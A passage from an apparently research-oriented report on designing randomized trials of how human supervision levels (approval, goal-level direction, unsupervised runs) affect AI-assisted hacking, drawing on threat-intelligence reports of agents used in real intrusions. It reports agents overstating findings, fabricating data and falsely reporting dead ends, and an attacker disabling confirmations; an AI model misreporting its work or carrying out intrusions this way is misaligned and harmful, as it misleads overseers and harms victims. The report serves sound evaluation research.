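Poor adherence is expensive. By convention, researchers recruit enough people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap (this chance is called power), using a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there is no gap. The number needed in each condition is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. Because the gap is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of people. The table returns to the simple version of the example, in which clicking through costs nothing. Its last column uses a stricter test with a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new causal claims.

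| Share of approval group who really review | Success rates | People per condition, 5% test | People per condition, 0.5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35% and 55% | 94 | 159 |
| Half | 45% and 55% | 389 | 659 |
| A quarter | 50% and 55% | 1,562 | 2,650 |

The adherer estimate doesn't reduce the sample sizes needed. Dividing the gap by 0.5 doubles both the gap and its margin of error, so a trial with 389 people per condition and half of them adhering would yield an estimate of 20 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 34. A trial with 94 per condition and perfect adherence would be just as precise. Improving adherence may therefore cost less than recruiting more people. If better training and a clearer approval screen raised the share who actually review from 50 to 70 percent, the trial would need 196 people per condition instead of 389.

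Existing studies are much smaller than this. RAND's hacking trial had 157 participants, enough to detect a gap of roughly 22 points between two equal groups, or roughly 32 points with four groups, when success rates are near 50 percent. The median sample in the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees was 110, enough to detect a gap of about 27 points with two groups.

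Not everyone thinks uplift studies should aim for statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes the development of a test protocol with volunteers, concludes that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for this work, because regulators and designers need to understand how AI changes people's behavior more than they need a single yes-or-no answer. This is a fair point about pilots, where a close description of ten novices may teach a team more than a significance test would. But a claim that one supervision level produces more successful attacks than another is a claim about a difference in rates, and small groups can show large differences by chance even if no one runs a significance test.

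### Trial layouts

How a team divides its participants among supervision levels matters nearly as much as how many participants it has. The table assumes success rates near 50 percent and 157 participants who all keep to their assigned level.

| Layout | Smallest gap it can reliably detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Four parallel groups, one per level | 32 points between any two | Weak on every comparison |
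| Two parallel groups | 22 points | Answers one question |
| Consent and takeover, each switched on or off | 22 points for each | May miss an effect of one that depends on the other |
| One group of people against 500 unsupervised runs | 13 points | Measures only what the operator adds |
| Everyone works at two levels | 13 points | Learning carries over |
| Two groups, randomized within two skill tiers | 22 points overall, 32 within a tier | Can't tell whether the tiers differ unless their gaps are 45 points apart |

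With so few people, a trial with four parallel groups, one for each condition, would probably produce six inconclusive pairwise comparisons. Most teams would do better to choose the two conditions that matter for a particular decision. For example, a developer deciding whether to let users switch off approval needs to compare only per-action approval and goal-level direction.

The third layout also has four groups, but it uses every participant to estimate both the effect of approval and the effect of takeover. Half the participants must approve each of the agent's actions and half need not, and a random half of each half may take over from the agent. Comparing everyone who must approve actions with everyone who need not gives the effect of approval, and the effect of takeover is found the same way. Testing whether approval matters more when takeover is forbidden would require about four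 times as many participants as detecting a main effect of the same size.

Unsupervised runs can make a trial more precise without more participants. If all 157 people work under goal-level direction and the researchers add 500 capability-test runs from the same starting prompt, they can detect an operator's contribution of about 13 points. Reaching that precision with two groups of people would take more than 450 participants. However, the runs can stand in for only one condition.

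Having each person work at two levels, on different challenges and different days, removes much of the variation between people. The 13 points in the table assume a correlation of 0.3 between a person's two results. But what a person learns on the first day may help her on the second. Researchers can randomize the order, but this cancels the effect of practice only if practice helps equally in both directions, and it may not. A novice probably learns more for her chatbot day by watching an agent finish an attack than she learns for her agent day by using a chatbot. Suppose the true success rates are 25 percent with chat-only advice and 40 percent under goal-level direction, and that coming second raises the chat-only rate by 12 points and the goal-level rate by 4. The averages over both orders are then 31 and 42 percent, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 11.

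The level assigned on the first day may also affect adherence on the second, since someone who has spent a day letting an agent run freely might have little patience for approving its actions the next day. If the two orders give clearly different results, researchers can analyze only the first day's data, as in an ordinary two-group trial.

Randomizing within skill tiers has almost no downside and guarantees that each condition gets its share of experienced people. Several of the practitioners also recommended grouping participants by experience with AI. Teams should be careful when comparing the tiers afterward. In RAND's trial, the estimated gain on the easiest chain was 13 points larger for novices than for technical participants, but a trial would need about 1,860 people to detect a difference of that size reliably with success rates near 50 percent.

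### Taking a bundle apart

A supervision level combines several features, so a difference in results between two levels doesn't show which feature caused it. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) shows how an extra group can help separate their effects. In the trial, run at Microsoft on one of its own products, 167 professional security analysts were asked to sort 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. A control group saw the emails in random order. An "Aware" group saw the emails that the agent had classified as malicious first, along with its verdicts and reasons. A "Blind" group saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but with no hint that AI was involved.

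Bono then calculated how the Aware and Blind groups would have performed if they had reviewed only the emails the agent flagged, while the control group still worked through its whole queue. The Aware group would have found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. About 83 percent of that gain came from the shorter queue, which needed no cooperation between analyst and agent, and 17 percent from knowing the agent's verdicts and reasons. Without the Blind group, a reader might have credited the entire gain to people and AI reasoning together. (Bono left out 13 people who had scored below 40 percent, an exclusion based on results of the kind criticized above, but reports that it didn't change the overall findings.)

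The delay-only group could serve the same purpose in a supervision trial. If everyone in the approval group reads the requests, the success rates might be 55 percent under goal-level direction, 43 percent with a delay as long as approval takes, and 35 percent with approval. Waiting would then account for 12 of the 20 percentage points lost, and people's decisions for the other 8. For this purpose, the delay has to match the time it takes to read a request carefully, which is longer than the time it takes to click.

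Bono also planted errors by reversing some of the agent's verdicts. Analysts checked the agent's verdict when it called an email malicious but tended to accept it when it called one harmless. When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, analysts who saw the verdict made the same mistake 54 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent in the control group, a difference well within chance. When it wrongly called an email harmless, they missed the threat 46 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent in the control group.

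An attacker's agent gives a similar reassurance when it reports that a route is closed and there is nothing more to find. Planted proposals don't test whether an operator questions such reports, so a trial could also plant one false report of a dead end and correct it after ten minutes if the operator hasn't challenged it.

### Trials that have varied supervision

No published hacking study appears to have randomly assigned people to two or more supervision levels, and that includes the studies by Yu and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues. A few experiments on other kinds of work come closer to this design.

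Yan's study is the nearest. It compared approving every action, approving only those that a model had flagged, and writing standing rules in advance. The final analysis covered 113 people. Participants with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 32). Yan assigned participants at random at first, but later recruited extra people for the standing-rules condition alone. These late recruits don't explain the gap, which was 25 points (interval 10 to 40) among the 94 participants from before that change.

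The rules failed mainly because people left most decisions until the agent asked. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the overreach, so their supervision was much closer to per-action approval than the condition's name suggests. The experiment is also a poor guide to attacks because it measured how well people stopped unwanted actions. Nearly everyone's agent completed the required tasks, which left little room for supervision to improve or reduce success.

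*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) also used three levels. An agent wrote messages for participants, who had to approve every message, had to approve only those that might reveal something sensitive, or watched the agent send everything itself. The study was about privacy and trust, not how well people performed. Bojinov (2026), in *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, registered a much larger trial, in which a company planned to randomize about 2,000 employees among four conditions. It compares custom-built agents, a central agent and standard AI tools rather than levels of supervision, and the registration contains no results.

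Only *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured how supervision affected task success. The study divided 248 people among four conditions, in which they could edit the agent's plan, approve or change each of its actions, do both, or do neither. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and handled six simulated errands such as booking a flight. It completed 54 percent correctly with no human involvement, 53 percent when people supervised only the actions, 47 percent when they edited only the plan, and 56 percent when they did both. None of these differences was statistically significant.

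Most participants used the control they had. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 edited at least one, and 114 of the 124 who supervised actions changed at least one action. The others may have been inattentive or may have read everything and agreed with it, but edit counts alone don't show which.

Another analysis by He and colleagues shows how easily selection bias can arise. To study the actions separately from the plans, they left out every errand on which a participant's edits had made the plan worse. Average success rose from 47 to 50 percent in one plan-editing condition and from 56 to 58 percent in the other. No errands were dropped from the other conditions, because participants there could not edit plans.

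The overall averages hide large effects in opposite directions. On an alarm-setting task, the agent's plan was already correct, and letting people edit it reduced success from about 92 percent to 78 percent. On a trip-planning task, the agent usually picked an unsuitable itinerary, and letting people supervise its actions raised success from about 5 percent to 22 percent. If hacking works the same way, a trial that mixes challenges the agent can solve alone with challenges it can't might find no average effect of supervision, even though supervision had a large effect on both kinds. Researchers should decide in advance to sort challenges by the agent's unsupervised success rate and report results separately for each kind.

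## Which level matches what attackers do

A team that can compare only two supervision levels will probably want one of them to be the level that real attackers use. That could mean the level most attackers use now, the level the most harmful ones use, or the level attackers will use by the time somebody acts on the results, and these may all be different. A bank that wants to know what its everyday attackers gain from AI cares about the most common workflow. A developer checking whether a model has crossed a danger threshold cares about the most harmful one. A government drafting a rule that takes effect in two years has to think about future attackers.

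### The most common use

Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) reports that attackers mostly used AI to produce text, code or media, while people kept control of objectives, targets and deployment. Microsoft had seen attackers experiment with agents but not use them on a large scale, largely because agents were still unreliable and risky to operate.

Data from Anthropic support the same conclusion. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. 560 accounts (67 percent) had used AI to develop malicious software, but only 54 (6.5 percent) had used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. Since 80 percent had used Claude Code, most of the account holders had an agent but did not use it for that part of an intrusion.

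Neither source counts attacks. Microsoft describes uses of AI, so a thousand drafted emails may carry more weight in its description than one break-in. Guru and colleagues included only accounts detailed enough to classify, which probably leaves out the most casual misuse.

Chat-only advice is the closest trial condition, because the person acts on the target herself. But the chat-only condition described earlier has code execution switched off, and many of these attackers had an agent that could write and test programs on their own computers. A trial of the most common workflow should let the AI write and test programs this way and block only its access to the target.

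### Who decided what in the notable cases

Some of the more serious operations look different. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. The table sorts these cases by how much people did while the AI was working. Labels beginning with "GTG" are Anthropic's names for the groups it tracks.

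| What people did | Who worked this way | What the AI did | Closest trial condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for help in conversation | Various attackers | Helped build malicious software and surveillance systems | Chat-only advice |
| Made each targeting decision | GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group | Carried out operations against the targets | Goal-level direction |
| Gave little input for hours or days | GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of a criminal collective; GTG-50020, a criminal operation; GTG-50029, a lone hacktivist | Worked on several victims at once, as teams of agents | Goal-level direction or an unsupervised run |
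| Nothing, once they had set a schedule | GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group; GTG-20006 | Ran recurring jobs | Unsupervised run |

GTG-20006 appears twice because it worked at more than one level. People made its targeting decisions one by one, but scheduled jobs maintained its access to victims and collected their data with nobody involved. GTG-50020 also varied its supervision. In one of its systems, a person set the scope for each target before the agents began, while in another, agents looked for weaknesses and exploited them unsupervised.

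The scheduled jobs are weaker evidence of unsupervised hacking than they first appear, because neither group's jobs show an attack that ran from beginning to end without a person. GTG-10007's scheduled agents gathered publicly accessible material, which isn't an intrusion, and its members took part by hand in some of the break-ins. GTG-20006's jobs collected data from victims that the group had already compromised.

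Anthropic adds that people stayed heavily involved in the steps that mattered most to them: choosing targets, reviewing what the agents had found and making money from the results. It also warns against equating autonomy with harm, since several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step. Autonomy made attacks cheaper and let one person pursue more victims, but it didn't determine how badly each victim was harmed. A developer who wants to test the most harmful workflow therefore can't just pick the most autonomous condition.

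### From August 2025 to late 2026

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from organizations and extort them. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month. The AI advised the criminal and acted on victims' networks, following standing written instructions. According to Anthropic's simulated summary of a session, the criminal had disabled confirmations, so the level of supervision was apparently not per-action approval.

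Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had targeted about 30 organizations and gotten into a handful. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic says people were involved at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign.

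People chose the targets and decided when the agents could go from exploring a target to attacking it, whether the agents could use stolen credentials to go further, and what data to take. Anthropic gives two examples. In one, the agents worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, the agents worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If the shorter reviews went with the shorter runs, people supplied 3 to 5 percent of the combined time. The estimate of 10 to 20 percent may be higher because it also covers work such as choosing targets.

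This arrangement doesn't quite match any of the four trial conditions. The agents took far too many actions for anyone to approve each one, but they needed consent at certain points, which goal-level direction doesn't require. The arrangement most resembles the compulsory plan approval suggested earlier for a five-step attack chain, with about five decisions.

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. The lone hacktivist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. Some of the criminals, who often didn't understand the victim's network themselves, gave their agents general goals and let them retry until the task was complete.

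The trend toward less supervision is probably real, but Anthropic has described the trend's starting point inconsistently. In August 2025, it wrote that AI made tactical and strategic decisions in the extortion case. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, describing Claude as "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, comparing the same case with the espionage campaign, Anthropic described the humans in the extortion case as "very much in the loop". Both descriptions can be true, since an AI can execute everything while a person directs it. But a reader who saw only the later one would think that supervision had fallen more in those months.

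Another reason for caution about the espionage campaign is that Anthropic inferred the AI's share of the work partly from the speed and volume of requests, and the next day it corrected its figure from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person to approve each request. Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the attackers had to check its claims carefully. Unreliable results give people a reason to stay involved even if they would rather not.

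### What other observers have found

Google's reports show a similar change. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described productivity gains in research, deception and software development during late 2025. The May edition described attackers using AI on an industrial scale, which doesn't show how closely they supervised it. By September, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, Google was finding that attackers increasingly gave agents objectives and tools and had them carry out several stages with far less human direction. That is close to the definition of goal-level direction.

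These findings are especially useful because Google draws on investigations by Mandiant, its incident response business, as well as on evidence of misuse of its own models. Investigators who examine a victim's network can find attacks that used any company's AI.

In one case Mandiant investigated, agents helped steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the attacker first broke into an organization's cloud systems and then set up the agents, which dealt with problems without an operator. But ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, which covers the same research, says the attackers also used agents for the original break-in.

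In November, Google reported what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, adds that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed, leaving noisy traces. If this was the first, then by Google's standard the earlier operations that Anthropic describes as autonomous must have had some human input.

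Switzerland has also confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents, four of them successful, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Victims are less likely to notice attacks that fail early, so these counts don't give a reliable success rate. "Using AI agents" also covers every level of supervision, from per-action approval to an unsupervised run. The security company TrendAI found both autonomous and AI-assisted attacks when it analyzed three campaigns, according to an October article in The Hacker News.

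Microsoft has been more cautious. Its *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (April 2026) says that campaigns still typically have a human in the loop, rather than fully autonomous AI running them. An attacker in any of the three conditions with an operator is "in the loop", so this conflicts only with the idea that unsupervised runs were common. By October, Microsoft's *Security Insider* summary of the company's annual report said that agents were beginning to automate more of the attack chain.

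News coverage can make this body of evidence look larger than it is. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) covers Google's November finding, and CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summarizes Anthropic's September report, so neither is a separate confirmation.

### Why counting techniques doesn't help

Investigators usually describe an attack by listing its techniques, and many use a standard catalog named MITRE ATT&CK. A trial team can't use this catalog to find the right supervision level by checking which condition produces the same techniques as real attacks. Guru and colleagues matched 13,873 observed actions to its entries, but found no entries for an agent that links the stages of an attack, changes course on its own or acts without human intervention.

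The catalog of techniques leaves out much about an attack, including how closely a person supervised the AI. Anthropic gave the group behind the espionage campaign the maximum risk score of 100, yet the group had used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. The median account had used 16, and several low-risk accounts had used more than 30. Two attackers could use the same 30 techniques and have identical entries in the catalog, even if one approved every action and the other left the AI unattended.

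An attacker's choice of product doesn't reveal the supervision level either. Someone with a coding agent may approve each action, let the agent run unattended overnight, or use it only to write a program that they run themselves. Guru and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in risk among people who used only a chatbot, only a coding agent or only direct access to the model.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the study to 56 percent in the second. The increase partly reflects more work inside victims' networks, although better detection may also have contributed. Since the risk score combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the potential impact, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean less human supervision.

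Anthropic is discussing with MITRE, the organization that maintains the catalog, how to record this behavior. The most useful additions for trial design would be who had to give approval and at which points, how long the agent worked between human inputs, and whether anyone took over. Investigators often won't know all of this, but even a partial record would help researchers choose realistic conditions.

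### Is goal-level direction the realistic condition?

The reports suggest a simple argument for building trials around goal-level direction:

1. In serious attacks, agents now act directly on the target.
2. The attackers don't approve each action.
3. They do set the goal, and they redirect the agent or take over when they need to.
4. Goal-level direction is therefore the realistic condition.

Agents acted directly on targets in most of the cases Anthropic chose to publish, and Google's and Switzerland's findings show that this isn't limited to one company's models. But Anthropic says its cases are notable and novel, not typical. The premise that attackers let agents act directly on targets is therefore true of a growing number of serious attacks, but not of the most common use of AI.

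The evidence that attackers have given up approving each action is good but incomplete. Nobody can approve several operations per second, but a person who "directed every step" of a serious compromise may well have approved each action or performed some of them. Attackers who need to stay hidden also have a reason to supervise closely, since one careless action could lose them months of access. Google's finding that automated tools leave noisy traces supports this. However, GTG-20006 was an espionage group and still gave agents part of the work of avoiding detection. Attackers may now approve each action only in the most delicate parts of an attack.

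The argument's weakest point is its assumption that attackers step in while the agent is working. Anthropic emphasizes that people choose targets, review results and make money from them, but they can do the first before the run starts and the other two after it ends. Someone who does nothing during the run is launching unsupervised runs. The espionage campaign clearly involved decisions during the attack, but the criminals who let agents keep trying until a task was complete may have made hardly any. Counting how often attackers redirect agents or take over from them, much as Yu and colleagues counted inputs in their trial, would settle the question. Hacking competitions and bug bounties can't replace that count, because entrants aren't randomly assigned to their methods and have little to lose if someone notices them.

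Selection could distort the evidence on every premise. Anthropic can see only what attackers do with its own models, so its logs miss work that a person does by hand elsewhere. If AI did 85 of every 100 units of work that Anthropic could see, and people did another 25 units out of its sight, the AI's true share would be 85 out of 125, or 68 percent.

Detection can distort the picture further. An autonomous operation sends many requests, and Anthropic reports that the sustained nature of the espionage campaign is what eventually triggered detection. Write *s* for the true share of operations that are highly autonomous, *a* for the chance that a company detects one of those, and *h* for the chance that it detects a more hands-on operation. The autonomous share among detected operations is then

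*sa* / [*sa* + (1 − *s*)*h*]

If 20 percent of operations are highly autonomous, and the company detects 60 percent of those but only 20 percent of the rest, the autonomous share among detected cases is 43 percent. Anyone who treated the published cases as a representative sample would think autonomy was about twice as common as it is. Published cases could also understate autonomy, because attackers who run a downloadable model on their own computers never appear in a developer's logs, and they may be the ones most willing to let an agent work unsupervised.

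Goal-level direction is still the best single choice for a team studying the serious attacks of 2026. The next best is the same condition with required human approval at a few points, as in the espionage campaign. A team that can run both should, because published cases can't show whether the approval steps helped the attackers or only slowed them down.

### When will somebody use the results?

A trial's conditions can become outdated before anyone reads the results. In September 2025, RAND began its trial of people using chatbots, and Anthropic detected a state-sponsored group running agents against about 30 organizations. Microsoft said in March 2026 that attackers hadn't used agents at scale, but that October it described agents automating more of the attack chain.

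Attackers may need to supervise even less as they gain access to better models. In the cyber operations that Anthropic reported in September, attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable or Mythos models. In RAND's retest, an agent needed only minimal help, which also suggests that attackers may soon be able to leave agents unsupervised on some targets with little effect on the results.

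Even so, people may remain involved in attacks. Agents may continue to report successes they haven't achieved, and someone who expects to profit from a break-in will want to check. An attacker also has more to lose than a research team if an agent does something reckless.

Nobody can predict the typical workflow two years ahead, so a team that wants lasting results should include both goal-level direction and unsupervised runs. After the trial ends, the team can repeat the unsupervised runs with newer models. If the unsupervised success rate catches up with the rate people achieved in the trial, the trial's human conditions have probably lost their relevance. But the newer models might also raise the success rate of people using them, so only a new trial could measure what an operator still adds.

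### Matching the condition to the attacker

No single trial can represent a teenager, an extortion gang and an intelligence service, so the table lists a suggested supervision level to start from for each kind of attacker in the reports.

| Attacker | Suggested condition | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who uses AI mainly to prepare | Chat-only advice with code execution on | Novices and people with some skill |
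| Criminal or hacktivist pursuing many victims | Goal-level direction, with several targets at once | People with months of practice using agents |
| Espionage group trying to stay hidden | Goal-level direction with compulsory consent at key points | Professional testers facing active defenders |

Anthropic found that a hacktivist, a criminal crew and an espionage group worked in similar ways, and it no longer treats sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind an attack. Researchers should therefore choose a condition based on evidence of how the attacker they want to study works, and update it when that evidence changes.

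Giving participants several targets matters because it limits how closely they can watch each agent. A participant with one practice network can watch one agent all day, but some of the attackers in Anthropic's report handled dozens of victims in parallel. GTG-50020 attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. At that pace, a single operator working eight hours a day would have had about an hour for each company. A trial with one target per person allows much more human attention per agent, even if its rules for stepping in are realistic.

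Researchers could randomly assign participants one, five or twenty identical copies of the network and measure the success rate per copy and the total number of successes. If the rate per copy hardly falls as the number of copies rises, the operator's attention contributes little. The limit on paid model use should apply to each copy, because otherwise participants with twenty copies would also have less computing for each. Researchers should then report total spending, which would be up to twenty times as high as with one copy.

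### Supervision that changes during an attack

Real operators often supervise some phases of an attack more closely than others, so a trial can do the same. With four levels and five steps, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible schedules, far too many to test. A team should instead take a schedule from a documented case. For the novice trial, one based on the November 2025 campaign could look like this:

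| Step | What the participant must decide first | What happens during the step |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Confirm the target | The agent works alone |
| Enter | Review the findings and consent to the attack | The agent acts freely |
| Expand | Consent to the use of any access it has gained | The agent acts freely |
| Locate | Nothing | The agent works alone |
| Retrieve | Choose what to take | The agent retrieves it |

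The harness would have to enforce these points, since an agent might otherwise treat consent to one step as consent to the next. The harness can block access to later parts of the practice network until the participant answers.

At ten minutes each, the four decisions would delay the attack by 40 minutes, as much as 240 approvals at ten seconds each. A trial could therefore compare this schedule with per-action approval and have similar delays in both conditions, but very different decisions. If participants succeeded more often with the four decisions, a longer delay under per-action approval could not explain the difference.

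A more ambitious design would randomize again at every step whether the agent needs human consent. This could show, for example, that human review helps before the agent enters the network but not while it expands its access. The comparison at each step would be fair among the people who reached it. But few novices would reach the later steps, so researchers would need to start some people partway through the attack chain.

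### Letting participants choose

When nobody knows which level attackers use, researchers can add a condition in which participants choose their own level and can switch at any time. The harness would offer chat-only advice, per-action approval and goal-level direction, and would record every switch. Unsupervised runs need no separate setting, because participants under goal-level direction can already leave the agent alone. Yu and colleagues' trial came close to this design, but it had no comparison group with an assigned supervision level.

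A free-choice condition answers two questions. It shows which levels people prefer, and it shows whether choosing helps them. Let *p*(F) be the success rate of people who may choose, *w*ₖ the share of them who start at level *k*, and *p*(*k*) the success rate of people whom the researchers assigned to that level. The value of being able to choose is then

*p*(F) − Σ *w*ₖ *p*(*k*)

Suppose 10 percent of the free-choice group start with chat-only advice, 20 percent with per-action approval and 70 percent with goal-level direction. With the invented success rates of 25, 20 and 40 percent, people randomly assigned in those proportions would succeed 34.5 percent of the time. If the free-choice group succeeds 38 percent of the time, choosing adds 3.5 percentage points, including the benefit of switching partway through. A negative difference would mean people tend to choose levels that suit them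 badly, for example because approving everything feels safer.

Detecting a 3.5-point difference would take thousands of people, so most teams should treat participants' choice of supervision level as the main result. With 50 participants, a team could estimate the 70 percent share to within about 13 points. It should not compare success between people who chose different levels, since those groups are self-selected.

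Defaults can distort which supervision level participants choose. If the harness opens in per-action approval, some participants will stay there because they never look at the settings. The software should make everyone choose a level before starting and list the options in random order. Participants also need to practice every level before choosing. Even then, novices may not choose as experienced attackers would, since experienced users of coding agents let the agents run without approval more often than new users do.

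Unlike attackers, participants also don't risk arrest if the agent sets off an alarm, so they have little reason to supervise it closely. Researchers can imitate that risk by randomly assigning half of the free-choice group to lose part of their bonus whenever a simulated defender detects them. If those people choose per-action approval more often than the other half, or switch to it at the riskiest steps, that would support the idea that attackers still approve individual actions where stealth matters.
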